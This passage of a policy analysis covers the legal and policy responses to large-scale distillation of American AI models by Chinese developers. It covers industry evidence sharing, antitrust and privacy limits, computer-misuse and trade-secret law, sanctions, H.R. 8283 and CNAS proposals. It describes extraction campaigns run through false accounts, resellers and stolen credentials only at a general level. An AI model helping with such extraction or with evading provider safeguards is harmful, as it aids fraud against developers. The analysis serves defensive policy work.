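Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 0.1% of their customers, independently of one another. If they all honour one another's bans, a customer of all five has about a 0.5% chance of losing access to all of them. A match from another company should therefore prompt a closer look rather than an automatic ban, and someone has to be responsible for removing false entries.

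### Antitrust and privacy limits on sharing

Antitrust law makes companies cautious about this kind of cooperation, because competitors who agree on which customers to refuse may be organising an illegal boycott. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, since it is technical and doesn't involve prices. Congress then exempted such sharing from antitrust liability in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

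CNAS argues that distillation doesn't fit neatly under either, because a copier abuses a commercial service and needn't break into anything or use malware. The 2015 law's future has also been uncertain. Congress had extended it only until 30 January 2026, and MeriTalk reported that lawmakers had left a longer renewal out of that year's defence bill. Representative Morgan Luttrell later proposed a renewal as an amendment in the House Armed Services Committee.

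The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, also restricts what service providers can disclose about their customers' communications and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's "rights or property", but nobody has settled whether this covers routine sharing across an industry. Account numbers and network addresses are easier to share than conversations. A hashed prompt is harder to classify because it contains no readable text but its only purpose is to identify a piece of text. European data protection law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but companies must limit the processing to what is necessary.

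### What the law already forbids

Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal. A developer that sues to stop a copier therefore has to base its case on how the copier obtained the model's answers.

Terms of service let a developer close an account and sue for breach of contract. But the copier may have signed up under a false name, in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. If it bought access from a reseller, it may never have agreed to the developer's terms.

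The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information doesn't break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who openly holds an account and uses the answers to train a rival model has therefore probably broken only a contract. Someone with a stolen API key is in a much weaker legal position. False accounts fall in between, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the Act as a more direct fit for them than trade-secret law. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that related payments could be money laundering.

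Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it is hard to apply to answers that any customer can buy. It applies more plausibly to hidden reasoning traces. American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, but not to obtain it through misrepresentation, so a trade-secret case might also depend on the use of false accounts. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows people to study and test a publicly available product. Just Security calls it a novel question whether large numbers of extracted outputs can qualify as a trade secret. Prosecutors are more used to cases in which someone takes files. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

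Copyright is unlikely to help the developer much. A US appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and most of a model's answers don't have one.

Even a strong legal case may not hold the people responsible to account if they are abroad. The defendants Microsoft named in its suit over stolen credentials were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. According to Just Security, indictments of people in China are likely to be hard to enforce whatever law prosecutors use.

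These difficulties mostly concern copying. Someone who assembles a cyberattack or a weapon is already committing a crime, however they divided the questions. Reading computer-misuse law broadly to cover probing could do more harm than good. It would threaten researchers who test safeguards without permission, and an extra charge is unlikely to deter people who intend to commit a serious crime.

### The White House memorandum and the threat of sanctions

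In his April memorandum, Michael Kratsios said the government planned to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International. It would also explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare published a sceptical response that welcomed the "governmental fist-shaking" but expressed doubt that the plan would frighten Chinese developers.

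US officials used stronger language in July. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior official had accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable to build Kimi K3. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. Supplying American technology to a foreign company on the Entity List requires a licence.

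By mid-October, the government had not put any company on that list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. In November it added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates, but over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware (*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

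The threatened listing might not stop copying. The Commerce Department doesn't count answers from a hosted model as a controlled item, so a listing wouldn't necessarily prohibit an American company from selling them. Even if it did, a company using false accounts could get access without a licence. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, when the government accused it of helping to modernise China's military. If the joint advisory is right, Z.AI copied American models on a large scale anyway.

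Just Security warns that China could respond to sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so such restrictions could hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the US House on 15 April. It would direct the State Department to identify foreign entities of concern that extract abilities from closed American models and publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the listed companies could then be added to the Entity List and face blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets and forbid Americans to do business with them.

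The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill a week later, by a vote of 43–0 according to The Lobby News. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), puts the spending needed at $35 million up to 2031, so neither opposition in the committee nor the price seems to have been the obstacle.

The bill was still at the committee stage in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Huizenga had also offered its text as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, the version of the 2027 defence bill that the House Rules Committee sent to the floor. The defence bill passes every year, which makes it an attractive place to put a smaller bill.

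By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three other measures to the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Those measures cover AI chips and the machines that make them, not distillation. If H.R. 8283 doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Both sponsors are Republicans, but the unanimous committee vote suggests that the idea could survive the change in party control.

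A more modest bipartisan bill appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on countering distillation attacks and would bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would be most useful to smaller developers, which can't build their own detection teams, but it wouldn't give anyone access to an aggregator's records.

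### Rules on computing power

The government has done more to restrict access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers some overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

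To comply, a data-centre operator has to know where its large customers are based, so the rule works partly as a customer-identification requirement. But it applies to rented computing power, not to questions sent to someone else's model. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers has the same limit, so even if the government adopted it, it would not cover a person with an ordinary chatbot account.

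Limits on computing power and defences against copying affect different stages of a Chinese developer's work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the defences to have an effect sooner, because developers use copied answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. The limits would do more to delay the next large model.

Z.AI's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who see both sets of measures as a threat. Their effects are hard to separate because Anthropic announced its new defences in October and the computing rule followed five weeks later. The model could also be late for ordinary reasons.

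### Measures outside the United States

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattack, and its introductory text mentions model theft and the circumvention of safety measures. The duty falls on the developer whose model is copied, and the act does not specifically make it an offence to distil someone else's model.

China would be the most important country to persuade, because its courts and regulators could reach the accused companies directly. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Khaleej Times. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

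Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and also found that Beijing encourages distillation to put cheaper AI into factories. A factory can legitimately use a small model distilled from a Chinese one, so this doesn't amount to encouraging false accounts. But it does mean China is unlikely to accept a rule against distillation itself. An agreement might be easier to reach on fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials, which Chinese AI companies also have reason to dislike.

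### What CNAS proposes

In its June report, CNAS argues that no single company or agency has enough visibility, authority and incentive to deal with copying. It wants the Justice Department and the FTC to state that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. Companies would then exchange these quickly through an industry forum, and a centre within NIST would publish good practice for smaller companies. The NSA would tell developers and cloud providers what it knows about the people and networks behind disguised accounts, and the government would sponsor security clearances for a few staff at the largest companies.

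These are the most convincing proposals in the report. They address a gap, don't require new legislation and can start with evidence that companies already hold. But guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC can only explain existing exceptions, and a judge could disagree with it.

CNAS's other proposals are meant to make copying harder. The Commerce Department would put foreign resellers and some careless foreign aggregators on the Entity List, other departments would press the countries that host them, and the Treasury would warn banks about payments to them. Resellers can close and reopen under new names, so CNAS would also tell American companies to watch for new resellers that share a listed reseller's staff, servers or payment channels.

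CNAS then wants the president to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order would freeze the assets of resellers involved in documented campaigns and forbid American companies from selling AI services to the Chinese developers behind them. If the developers continued, they would face blocking sanctions too. Just Security proposes a similar escalation but would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. Given what Z.AI is said to have done while on that list, starting with the resellers, as CNAS proposes, seems more likely to affect access.

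An emergency order could be challenged because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, and an opponent could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too.

CNAS asks Congress to pass H.R. 8283 and the Remote Access Security Act. The House has already passed the latter, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment, as Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. CNAS believes the act would cover questions sent to a hosted model as well as rented chips. But a licence requirement would mainly bind companies that deal under their real names, because a provider would have to find out who was behind a false account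 before it could apply the requirement.

### Objections to these measures

Sharing evidence across an industry could turn into surveillance of its users. CNAS's proposal would exclude conversations and personal information about legitimate customers. This is an important safeguard, but a company can't always tell who is legitimate until it has investigated. The NSA, whose main work is foreign intelligence, would also be involved, and people may reasonably doubt that a database built to catch model copying would be used only for that.

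Companies have a stronger case for sharing data to stop copying campaigns than to catch someone piecing together a harmful result. They can pursue copying campaigns largely with account data. To catch someone piecing together a harmful result, they would have to share what people wrote, which is the most intrusive form of sharing and much less likely to succeed.

Others object that these measures protect the largest American developers from competition. If those developers run the forum, they help decide what counts as suspicious. A start-up that runs the same tests on five developers' models might seem to each of them to be copying, and could lose access to the tools it needs to compete with them. Regulators could reduce this risk by allowing companies to share evidence of false identities, stolen credentials and evasion, but not evidence that a customer is building a rival product. An outside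 body could also hear appeals from customers who lose access.

American customers also benefit from Chinese models. In the investigation behind Garbarino and Moolenaar's report, Airbnb said it used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere had built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot. The two lawmakers concluded that the United States lacks open alternatives with comparable price and performance. If enforcement weakened the Chinese models, many of these customers would pay more. Supporters of enforcement reply that copied models are cheap partly because someone else paid to develop the abilities, and that American developers will invest less if they can't recover the cost. The strength of this argument depends on how much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese models, which remains in dispute.

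Another objection is that companies and officials present a commercial risk as a safety risk. H.R. 8283 gives some support to this view. The bill applies to closed American models and to entities linked to countries of concern, so it wouldn't cover an American company that copied the same abilities and released them without safeguards. An open model that can build working exploits is also equally dangerous whether its developer copied that skill or taught it independently, so a government mainly concerned with safety would judge models by what they can do.

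Just Security offers a different justification. It argues that the government has its own interest in keeping extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, whether or not American companies have behaved well. It cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts are good evidence that China's armed forces use the models, but they don't show that the systems depend on anything copied from an American model.
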